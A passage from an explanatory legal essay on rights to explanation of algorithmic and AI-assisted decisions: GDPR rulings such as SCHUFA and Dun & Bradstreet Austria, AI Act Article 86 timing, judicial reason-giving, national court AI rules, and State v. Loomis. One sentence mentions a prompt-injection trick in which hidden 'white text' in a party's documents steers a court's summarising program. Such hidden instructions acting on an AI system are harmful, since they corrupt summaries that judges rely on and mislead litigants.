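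The wording supported the sceptics, who included Wachter and Mittelstadt. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and isn't binding. Articles 13, 14 and 15 instead require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects or obtains someone's data, usually before it has decided anything, so it can only describe the system in general. The same words in Article 15 might well mean the same thing. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, replies that a request under Article 15 would be pointless if it produced only the same general description. By the time of the request, the organisation has made its decision and can be more specific.

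### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 (*To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case concerned a woman, OQ, whose loan application failed after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a negative report about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

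In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The ruling closed a gap in protection. On SCHUFA's view, nobody had to give OQ a useful explanation, because SCHUFA had no duty to provide the information it held and any lender that had the duty would have lacked the information. The Court of Justice also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which an organisation can break even if the person affected never objects.

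By the same reasoning, an agency that supplies scores to judges could be making automated decisions if the judges nearly always follow them, but that would be hard to show. In the American field trial described earlier, judges departed from the PSA's recommendations much more often than the German banks did from a low score. The Court of Justice did not specify how often a score must be followed for this to apply. A litigant would need figures on how often judges depart from the score, and only the court or the agency is likely to have them.

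### What the explanation must contain

An Austrian woman, CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The phone company turned her down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

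An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this answer was inadequate. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused because, it said, Dun & Bradstreet had already complied, although the company had told CK nothing new. She went to court again, and the judge appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert said she needed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

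In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what explanation the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The Court confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and the result in their own case, because they can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. This settled the old dispute over whether the GDPR gives such a right. The organisation must explain, briefly and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can tell which data it used. It must do so even if the system is complex.

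The company doesn't satisfy this duty by sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is short and clear enough for an ordinary person to understand. It also doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Because the objection is to complexity, a short points table like the PSA's, together with the person's own entries, would probably satisfy the duty. A company with a black-box model has to write an explanation that is simpler than the model, which raises the question of whether the explanation is faithful to it.

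The judges suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, similar to those Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The tenant might learn that the software would have accepted her if she had been in her job for a year instead of three months. But the judgment doesn't settle who chooses which data to vary, so unless a national court lets the tenant choose, a company could comply by reporting the counterfactual that suits it best.

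The judgment also points to people's simpler right, under the opening words of Article 15, to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and check that it is correct. This right applies whether or not a decision was automated. If the tenant's score includes another woman's unpaid bill, she can find it by asking the scoring company for her data, even if a judge made the final decision.

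### Trade secrets

SCHUFA told OQ that its weights were secret. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company can't withhold information just by calling it secret. If it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

An Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a law, because a member state can't decide in advance the outcome of weighing access against trade secrets. Under the GDPR, Idaho's claim that its table of amounts was a trade secret would have had to go through the same procedure, and a judge could have seen the table before the state used it to cut anyone's budget.

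National courts have begun to apply the ruling. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, Rijo reports.

### A right to an accurate explanation?

In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that the ruling may calm people down without helping them fight a decision. He reads it as excluding technical information such as the formula and the training data. The company writes the explanation and has an incentive to hide its mistakes. If the model is a black box, even an honest company may be unable to explain it reliably. He objects that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". He also expects companies to use the trade secret procedure to cause delay, since data protection authorities are already overloaded. In another piece, *Dun & Bradstreet*, he calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory.

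Some of this goes too far. An explanation of the principles "actually applied" has to be accurate, and the judges said Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the good score it sent CK and the assessment that lost her the contract. They also held only that a formula isn't enough by itself, not that nobody may have it. Radtke thinks that if someone needs the algorithm to assess an explanation, national courts have to consider disclosing it, perhaps only to the judge.

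Metikoš is right that the harder problem is knowing when an explanation is false. The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores was meant to help with this, but the Court of Justice did not say that CK must receive it. Exposing a false explanation usually requires testing the system, so a duty to be accurate is weak unless a judge or regulator uses the power to inspect it. The complaint about delay is also fair, since CK won her first judgment in 2019 and was still waiting for a proper answer in 2025.

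Regulators can at least impose large fines for violations. In October 2026 it became public that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €824,990,000 (European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had automatically blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The investigation began with complaints that a human rights group had collected from 171 French drivers. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has appealed.

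### The AI Act and decisions by humans

The AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops an AI system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, who uses it under their own authority. A court or judge that uses an AI system appears to be a deployer. Article 86 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

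The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive uses. The right does not extend to the critical infrastructure systems on that list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A litigant could easily meet this last condition, because a fair trial is a fundamental right.

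| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems in Annex III |
| Human involvement | None that is meaningful, or a score on which the decision-maker draws strongly | A human may make the decision |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the processing, including a scoring company | The deployer, such as a court |
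| Content | How the system used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role, and the main elements of the decision |

Suppose the judge treats the score as one piece of evidence and rules against the tenant. The GDPR gives her no right to an explanation of the score's logic, because the judge made a real decision. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the court would have to tell her that the judge had received a score, explain what part it played, and set out the main elements of the ruling, such as the size of the arrears and her income. The duty to give reasons already requires judges to state most of this, except for the role of the AI system.

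Article 86 doesn't expressly require the court to explain how the system calculated the score. The tenant could learn that a score counted heavily against her without learning why it was low. Metikoš hopes the Court of Justice will read the article more broadly, perhaps even as imposing a duty to use interpretable models, but accepts that this would require a radically different interpretation. A duty to explain a system's role seems a weak basis for restricting which kind of model a court may buy.

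Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). Radtke concludes that it has limited scope after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because almost every AI decision about a person processes personal data and so falls under the GDPR. He thinks Article 86 is mainly useful for explaining how AI systems contributed to a decision, which could help someone bring a product liability claim, for example. But he says little about the word "solely" in the GDPR. Where a human makes the decision, as in most court decisions, the GDPR right usually doesn't exist, so Article 86 wouldn't duplicate it.

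### What judges have to know about the system

Three other articles of the AI Act are meant to ensure that people who use a high-risk system can understand it. Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state its accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it automatically, and disregard it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

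These duties could expose errors that an explanation of one score would not reveal. If the instructions gave the accuracy for people like our defendant, the county might notice that the 60% estimate was too high. But the instructions go to the court, and nothing in Article 13 entitles the litigant to a copy. Six months is also a short time in litigation, so a person who sues over a wrong decision two years later may find that the logs are gone, unless the court or another law required a longer period.

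### Which court systems are high-risk?

Point 8 of Annex III covers AI systems intended for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority to help it in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to specific facts. A program that drafts judgments clearly qualifies. Software that only removes names from judgments or schedules hearings doesn't, because the preamble excludes purely administrative tasks. Many other systems are harder to classify. A search engine for case law, for example, helps a judge to research the law but doesn't apply it to anything, and the provision's use of "and" leaves it unclear whether a system has to do both.

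The system must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires that it "infers" from its input how to generate an output. A fixed points table may not meet this definition, so the PSA could fall outside Article 86, although it would be the easiest such tool to explain.

Even a listed system can escape. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and does only one of four things, which the law firm Paul, Weiss summarises as follows:

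- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone reviews it properly.
- It performs a preparatory task for one of the uses in Annex III.

A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, for example to predict behaviour, so the tenant's payment score would remain high-risk. The provider of a program that summarises case files, however, could argue that the program performs only a preparatory task. If the exemption applied, the tenant would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even though the program may strongly influence the ruling if the judge reads the summary instead of the file.

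The provider must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Lawmakers kept the registration duty in 2026, although the European Commission had wanted to drop it. Draft guidelines from the Commission describe the exemption as narrow, according to Paul, Weiss. Under the draft, forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a general-purpose chatbot out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials make such uses feasible and foreseeable. Someone who adapts a general model for a use in Annex III may become its provider, so a court that turns a chatbot into a drafting assistant could take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

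The Court of Justice may have to settle some of this in a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers (EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*). An expert wrote a report for the court with the help of software that may contain AI, and checked the software's calculations against his own knowledge. The Sofia District Court has asked whether such software counts as high-risk, and whether the expert must fully explain the algorithm, including its elementary calculations. EU Law Radar thinks that point 8 doesn't literally cover the software, because an expert isn't a judicial authority. But it suggests that the *SCHUFA* test would make more sense, in which case the answer would depend on whether the court draws strongly on the output. The words "on its behalf" may already cover the software if the court appointed the expert.

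### When do the duties begin?

Most of the AI Act's rules, including those for systems in Annex III, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed some of these rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, includes the new dates.

Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 6, 13, 14 and 26, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter that the lawmakers didn't postpone, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it grants a right only against users of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, doesn't yet apply.

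The right to an explanation under Article 86 seems to begin only in December 2027, when Article 6 takes effect. Annex III has no independent effect without Article 6, and nobody can apply the exemption in Article 6(3) before then. If the right already applied, a court would also have to explain a system whose provider doesn't yet have to supply instructions for interpreting it. One could still argue that the right applies now, because Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", the list exists, and the lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 but did not. A litigant loses little by asking for an explanation now, but the court will probably reply that the right has not yet begun.

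Commentators have given this mismatch little attention. Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, which was correct before the amendment. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows that date. Paul, Weiss gives December 2027 for the high-risk obligations in general and does not discuss Article 86.

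The question has already reached the Court of Justice, but too early. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the EU, 2025), the Sofia District Court asks about a phone company's claim against a customer over automatically generated bills. It asks whether Article 86 would let the court demand the source code, and whether the customer has a right to have a judge review the automated decision. In May, Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither this case nor the insurers' dispute could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet". Another difficulty is that Annex III doesn't mention phone bills.

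Older systems have even more time. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, there is also a final deadline of 2 August 2030. If courts count as public authorities and the starting date is 2 December 2027, the result is:

| System that a court uses | When the high-risk duties begin |
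|---|---|
| On the market in 2026, no significant change | By 2 August 2030 |
| On the market in 2026, significant redesign in March 2028 | March 2028 |
| New in 2028 | From the first day |

The postponement seems to cover all of a deployer's duties under the Act, including those in Article 86. A court could therefore buy a drafting program in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and owe litigants no explanation under the Act for almost three years. This gives courts a reason to keep old software and put off improvements.

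### Courts and criminal cases

Courts must comply with the GDPR, but data protection authorities may not supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. This exception is meant to protect judges from government interference. The Court of Justice reads "judicial capacity" broadly, and in 2022 applied it to a court that let journalists see documents from a case. If a judge refuses to explain an automated decision, the litigant can't complain to the data protection authority, as she could about a bank. She has to appeal or turn to whatever supervisory body exists within the judiciary. The authority can still investigate a private company that supplied a score used in the decision, which may be the more useful route.

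Criminal justice has its own data protection law, Directive 2016/680, which applies instead of the GDPR when police, prosecutors and criminal courts handle data about offences. Like the GDPR, it prohibits solely automated decisions that seriously affect people, unless a law allows them and provides safeguards, including human intervention. But its right of access doesn't include "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR's does. The directive mentions an explanation only in its preamble. The GDPR's preamble mentions one too, and the Court of Justice has since found a binding basis for it in the GDPR. National laws can also restrict access to protect an investigation.

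A European counterpart of our defendant could therefore ask for his data and have another man's missed hearing removed from his record, but he would have no clear right to learn how the system turned that entry into a score. Article 86 could fill part of this gap, because the directive doesn't already provide the same right. It would entitle him to an explanation of the score's role in his detention, if the tool falls under Annex III. Annex III has a separate entry for systems that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending, but this score predicts missed court dates and a judge uses it, so it would more likely have to fit under point 8.

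### Changes to the GDPR and the new British rules

The EU may soon change Article 22 itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, described in Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). To move away from treating Article 22 as a prohibition, the draft states when solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The member states agreed on their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The present Article 22 and both judgments continue to apply until an agreement takes effect. The AI Act's new dates were part of a separate law and are already final.

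The United Kingdom has gone further. It kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Article 22 had required an organisation to meet one of the three exceptions before it could let software make a significant decision. Rijo explains that organisations may now make such decisions automatically as long as they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The person affected now has to rely mostly on the safeguards after the decision.

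British courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account, but neither judgment binds them, because both came after the UK left the EU. A tenant in Manchester can still ask a company for meaningful information about the logic of an automated refusal. If the company answers with a formula, or refuses to reveal anything, citing trade secrets, she will have to persuade a British court to follow the European reasoning.

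## What must a judge say about using AI?

Article 86 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems and will probably not help litigants before December 2027. But judges have long had to state the grounds for their decisions, so a litigant who suspects that software influenced a ruling may ask whether this older duty requires the judge to mention its use.

### What Article 6 requires of a judgment

In Europe, the minimum standard comes from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it to require courts to give reasons, although the article doesn't mention them, since a hearing is hardly fair if nobody can tell whether the judge listened. Reasons show the parties that the court considered their arguments, help the loser decide whether to appeal, and let the public see that a decision rests on law and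 not on the judge's preferences.

*Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994) shows the minimum a court's reasons must contain. A landlord sued to end a lease, and one of the tenant's defences was that the landlord had sued too late. The appeal court ruled for the landlord without mentioning that defence. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, because the argument could have won the case and nobody could tell whether the judges had rejected it or overlooked it. A court must therefore answer any argument that could decide the case. It may ignore minor ones, and how much it has to write depends on the type of decision.

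An appeal court may also adopt the lower court's reasons. But in *Helle v. Finland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held that a court that does this must actually have addressed the essential issues, not merely endorsed the lower court's findings. The same condition should apply to a judge who adopts a draft written by a language model.

The duty to give reasons under Article 6 is mostly formal, because the Strasbourg court checks whether a court gave adequate reasons and seldom whether they were correct. The duty concerns the grounds of the decision, not how the judge arrived at them. Judges have long used clerks, textbooks and the parties' drafts, and Article 6 doesn't require them to list these. A judge who has a chatbot draft her judgment, checks it and answers the decisive arguments therefore seems to comply without mentioning the chatbot. She doesn't comply if she ignores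 a decisive argument, such as a tenant's point about a time limit, even if she publishes all her prompts.

### A proposal to widen the duty

Some legal scholars want to extend the duty to cover AI. They argue that giving reasons serves three aims, and that a judge's reliance on AI can undermine each of them:

- *Legitimacy.* People accept the rulings of judges they did not elect partly because those rulings rest on law. A score based on unrepresentative data, or a program that reflects its developer's values, brings in influences that no law authorised.
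- *Transparency.* A judge can't explain an output that she doesn't understand, so the loser can't see everything that led to the decision.
- *Accountability.* A judge who copies a recommendation has handed part of her job to a system with no democratic standing, and an appeal court can't properly review reasoning that she can't reconstruct.

The damage is much greater if the judge copies the AI's output than if she questions it and writes the judgment herself. The rights to an explanation in the GDPR and the AI Act do little to repair this damage, partly because only the person affected can use them, while a judgment also matters to the public.

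The proposed remedy has two parts. A *pragmatic explanation* states whether the judge used AI, when, and how far she relied on it. A *technical explanation* describes how the system works. In an invented judgment about the tenant from the last section, who is behind on her rent, the pragmatic explanation might be: "I used the court's program to summarise the 300 pages of letters. I read the lease and the payslips myself." The technical explanation might be: "The program is a language model. In tests it left out an important fact in 4 of 100 summaries."

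The full pragmatic explanation would be much longer. The judge would name the version of the tool and its known weaknesses, explain why she chose it, and reproduce her prompts. She would mark the passages the tool generated and describe her checks and training. She would also say whether she used it while reading into the case, establishing the facts, analysing the dispute, deciding, or writing up. The technical part would always describe the system in general and, where necessary, explain the particular output.

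The two invented sentences about the letters and the lease are probably more useful to the tenant than the rest, because they show her where to look for a mistake. The test result is also useful, but it is the same in every case, so the court service could publish it once for judges to refer to. An explanation of why the model wrote this summary is the least promising part, because a model's account of its own output may be false.

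The scholars' proposal would have judges state whether the AI changed their first view of the case. This comes close to making them reveal their true motives, though the proposal doesn't require that. A judge may not know whether the AI changed her view. If she read its summary before anything else, she never had an independent first view.

### What the wider duty would cost

The proposal comes with a long list of objections and leaves open whether the law should change. Most judges have no technical training. A course could teach them to recognise a tool's typical mistakes, but not to explain how a large model works internally. A judge who had to defend those workings in her judgment would also be answering for a company's product, much like the operators who take the blame for a machine's design.

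Requiring a full account of AI use would also add to judges' workload. If each account took ten minutes and a judge decided 600 small cases a year, she would spend 100 hours a year on them, although courts buy these programs to save time. She would soon use a standard paragraph saying that she had used an approved tool and carefully checked its output, and it would appear in every judgment, including those where she had checked nothing. Long technical passages could also make it harder for the parties to find the reasons they need.

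If judges gave more reasons, losing parties would have more to appeal against. In Brazil and Mexico, where the duty to give reasons is more demanding, parties often appeal only because they disagree with the reasoning. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, advised an inexperienced colleague never to give reasons, because his judgments would probably be right but his reasons would certainly be wrong.

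These objections are strong against the technical part and the longer list of pragmatic details, but weak against a two-sentence note saying which documents the judge read herself. Such a note needs no expertise and takes a minute to write. A false one would be a specific lie rather than a vague formula, which should discourage judges from writing it only for show.

### Is it enough to adopt the text and take responsibility?

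The opposing view, that even two sentences are unnecessary, underlies the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales. Judges there are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. They are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, and must always read the underlying documents.

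On this view, a judgment should be assessed only on its written reasons. It doesn't matter whether a clerk, a textbook or a chatbot suggested them if they are sound, and an appeal court can correct unsound reasons without knowing where they came from. Disclosure would only encourage the loser to demand the prompts and argue about them instead of the case. Article 50(4) of the AI Act follows similar logic. It requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest to disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A judgment that a judge has checked and signed would normally fall within the exception, if the rule covers judgments at all.

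Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, rejects the premise that the origin of reasons is irrelevant. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026), he argues that a court's power to bind the parties depends on a justification that a human judge has written for the case and can defend. If so, disclosing the use of AI could not make a judgment binding if a machine had effectively written it. Requiring the judge to write the justification seems too strict, given how much clerks already draft, but requiring the judge to be able to defend it is reasonable and gives the phrase "takes responsibility" some meaning.

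Suppose the judge meets that demand by writing her own reasons for evicting the tenant, and they are sound on the facts she considered. But she relied on the summary of the letters, which left out one in which the landlord agreed to wait for the money. If the tenant's lawyer raised that letter at the hearing, the judgment's failure to address it will be obvious, and *Ruiz Torija* gives the tenant a ground of appeal. If the tenant had no lawyer and only put the letter in the file, nothing in the judgment will look wrong. The tenant would have a reason to compare the summary with the file only after learning that there was a summary.

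What a judge must say therefore depends on what the tool did. She doesn't need to mention using it to correct her grammar. She needs to say little if she used it to find case law, because anyone can look up the cases she cites, as the lawyers did with the two withdrawn American orders. But if the tool selected or supplied the material she based her decision on, she must do more than give sound reasons, because readers can't learn from them what she never saw.

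Another part of Article 6 supports this distinction. It gives parties the right to know about and comment on evidence and submissions meant to influence the court. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), the Strasbourg court found a violation because one party never received comments that a lower court had sent to the appeal court, even though the comments contained nothing new. A payment score in the file is much like evidence, so the tenant should see it before the judge decides. A chatbot's answer to the judge's own question is more like a clerk's memo, which parties normally don't see. That comparison fails if the answer introduces a fact that neither side raised, such as the usual rent in the area.

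Another argument for disclosure comes from the English guidance itself, which warns judges about "white text", instructions hidden in a document so that software reads them but people don't. The landlord could use this trick to make a summarising program play down his letter. If the tenant knew that the court used such a program, she could have his documents checked.

The comparison with clerks also doesn't account for scale. A careless clerk affects one judge's cases, but a program that tends to leave out a certain kind of evidence can affect every court that uses it. Lawyers can't compare complaints, as they did in Michigan, if they don't know which judgments involved the program.

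Secrecy can also make people doubt a judge who did nothing wrong. Stolper, in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Article 6*, argues that a court may not appear impartial if it reveals little about AI's role, relies on AI too much or supervises it too little. This is a weaker reason for disclosure than the missing letter, because appearances can improve without the decision getting better.

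### What courts in five countries require

Court rules mostly agree that the judge remains responsible. They differ on what the litigant has to learn.

| | Must the judge tell the parties? | Who answers for errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Yes, if generative AI affects a substantive decision | The judge or other official who used it |
| England and Wales | Generally no | The judge |
| Brazil | The judge may choose | The judge |
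| India (a former chief justice's proposal) | Yes, whenever the court uses AI in their case | Not specified, but humans must decide |
| China | No express duty | The judge |

Colombia's rules grew out of a case about a boy with autism whose mother wanted his health insurer to stop charging fees and to pay for his transport. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld a ruling in the boy's favour and included ChatGPT's answers to several questions in his judgment. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) examined whether the judge or ChatGPT had decided the case. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had set out his view, the law, a precedent and the result before he turned to ChatGPT. The ruling would have been invalid if an AI system had decided the case without a judge's own assessment.

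The Constitutional Court inferred this sequence from the order of the written judgment. But a judge could consult a chatbot before deciding a case and still put its answers at the end of the judgment. This judge's questions also concerned how the case might be resolved, which suggests that he may not yet have decided it.

The judge had announced that he was using ChatGPT and printed both the questions and the answers. According to the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), the council that administers Colombia's courts, the Constitutional Court still considered this disclosure incomplete. It also criticised him for including information from ChatGPT that was not entirely accurate. A judge who uses AI must:

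- tell the parties;
- show why she is competent to use it;
- describe how the system works, including its abilities and limits;
- explain her use of it fully and understandably;
- reveal the data she used and their place in the decision;
- explain why the tool was necessary and suitable.

The duty to disclose AI use covers both pragmatic and technical explanations. The Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (December 2024) turned the judgment into detailed rules. When generative AI affects a substantive decision, the official must state the tool, model, provider, date, purpose and prompts, and mark any text that the tool produced. These details can go in a footnote or annex. The official must also declare that she has read and accepted the terms of use, but this declaration is unlikely to help a litigant.

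Some of the Colombian rules will be hard to follow. For substantive work, officials must avoid tools if they can't find out where the training data came from, how the tool processes the data or how it works. Taken literally, this would exclude most commercial language models. The rules also forbid using AI to assess evidence, but allow it to help summarise testimony if the official takes special care. These uses overlap, because choosing which of a witness's points to leave out of a summary involves some assessment of the evidence.

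England and Wales rely on the judiciary to control its own use of AI. Scottish Legal News reports that, under the October 2026 position statement, AI may not determine outcomes or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A steering group must approve new tools and uses. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every output, and adds that approved tools can't access the web. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says the statement complements its earlier guidance, so the rule that judges needn't describe their preparation still appears to apply. A litigant can learn what kinds of tools the courts are testing, but has no general right to learn whether the judge in their case used one.

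The same system expects more openness from litigants, witnesses and experts than from judges. Judges may ask litigants without a lawyer whether they used a chatbot and how they checked its answers. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI in statements and reports (Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026)). Treating witnesses differently from judges makes sense because a statement is valuable as the witness's own recollection, which a chatbot may change. Experts differ less from judges, since both have to give reasons that others can test.

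According to Itabira Online, Brazil's first rules on AI in the courts, from 2020, did not mention drafting judgments. The replacement, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), requires public reports in plain language so that litigants know about the use of AI "when applicable", provided this doesn't harm the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions. That condition is worrying because a court could cite its credibility as a reason to hide a use of AI that a litigant would want to question. Under Article 19, a judge who drafts with generative AI may decide whether to mention it in the judgment, but the court's internal system must log it. The judge remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it.

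The log could help an auditor find every case that involved a faulty program, but the tenant wouldn't learn from it that hers was one of them. If a system shows signs of violating fundamental rights, the bar association and prosecutors can see its impact assessment and request an audit. Brazil thus leaves most of the technical explanation to specialists. It also bars courts from basing decisions on systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending, rather than requiring an explanation of them.

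Former Chief Justice of India D. Y. Chandrachud proposed five tests for courtroom AI in November 2026. Jha reports in *Bail can't be based on probability scores* that one would require courts to tell litigants whenever they use AI in a case, and another would prohibit probability scores in decisions about personal liberty. The other three concern human control, people without digital access, and data security. The tests aren't binding, but Kerala's High Court adopted a binding policy for its district courts in July 2025. The policy forbids judges to use AI to reach findings or judgments, holds them fully responsible for their orders, and requires courts to record each use of an AI tool and how a human checked the result.

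In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that allows AI to assist judges but not to decide cases. AI results are only for reference, and the judge bears the final responsibility. Courts must describe the functions and limits of their AI products in terms that users can easily understand, but the opinion doesn't expressly require a judge to tell the parties that she used one. Users may also refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. That right seems intended for people who use a court's AI service themselves, and it doesn't let a litigant find out what the judge used.

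## What do United States courts and statutes require?

The United States has no general law like the GDPR that entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision. A litigant who wants an explanation has to argue for it under the Constitution, the rules of evidence, or a statute about a particular kind of decision, such as refusing a loan.

The constitutional argument relies on due process, the rule that the government may not take away a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden the safeguard would place on the government. An explanation of a score is one possible safeguard, so it should matter whether it would help anyone catch a mistake. The two best-known cases on secret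 scores reached different results.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report contained three COMPAS scores, all high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision, and the scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

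Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the law entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the scores because Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, kept secret how it weighted the inputs. He also argued that a score based on group statistics denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS should not have taken his sex into account.

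In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen the questions and answers listed in his report and could have corrected them, and Northpointe had explained in its guide for practitioners that the scores depended largely on criminal history. The court distinguished *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), where a judge imposed a death sentence after reading a confidential passage that the defence never saw. In Loomis's case, the judge didn't know the formula either. The scores also hadn't decided the sentence, since the judge said later that it would have been the same without them. The court accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates and that including sex made the scores more accurate.

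The argument about checking the answers is partly sound, but a list of answers can't expose a wrong estimate like our defendant's 60%, and a secret weighting could easily contain that kind of mistake. The distinction from *Gardner* is less convincing because, if nobody in the courtroom knows the formula, the defence still can't respond to it and the judge can't evaluate it either.

The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

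- the company has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin;
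- its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

According to a 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, these warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because judges aren't told how serious the criticisms are and can't evaluate the tool themselves. The warnings are also the same in every file, so a judge who reads them beside a score of 8 can't tell whether the defendant's correct score is 5, 8 or 10, and the defendant's lawyer has nothing new to test. The warning about the missing Wisconsin study is the most useful of the five, because the state could carry out that study.

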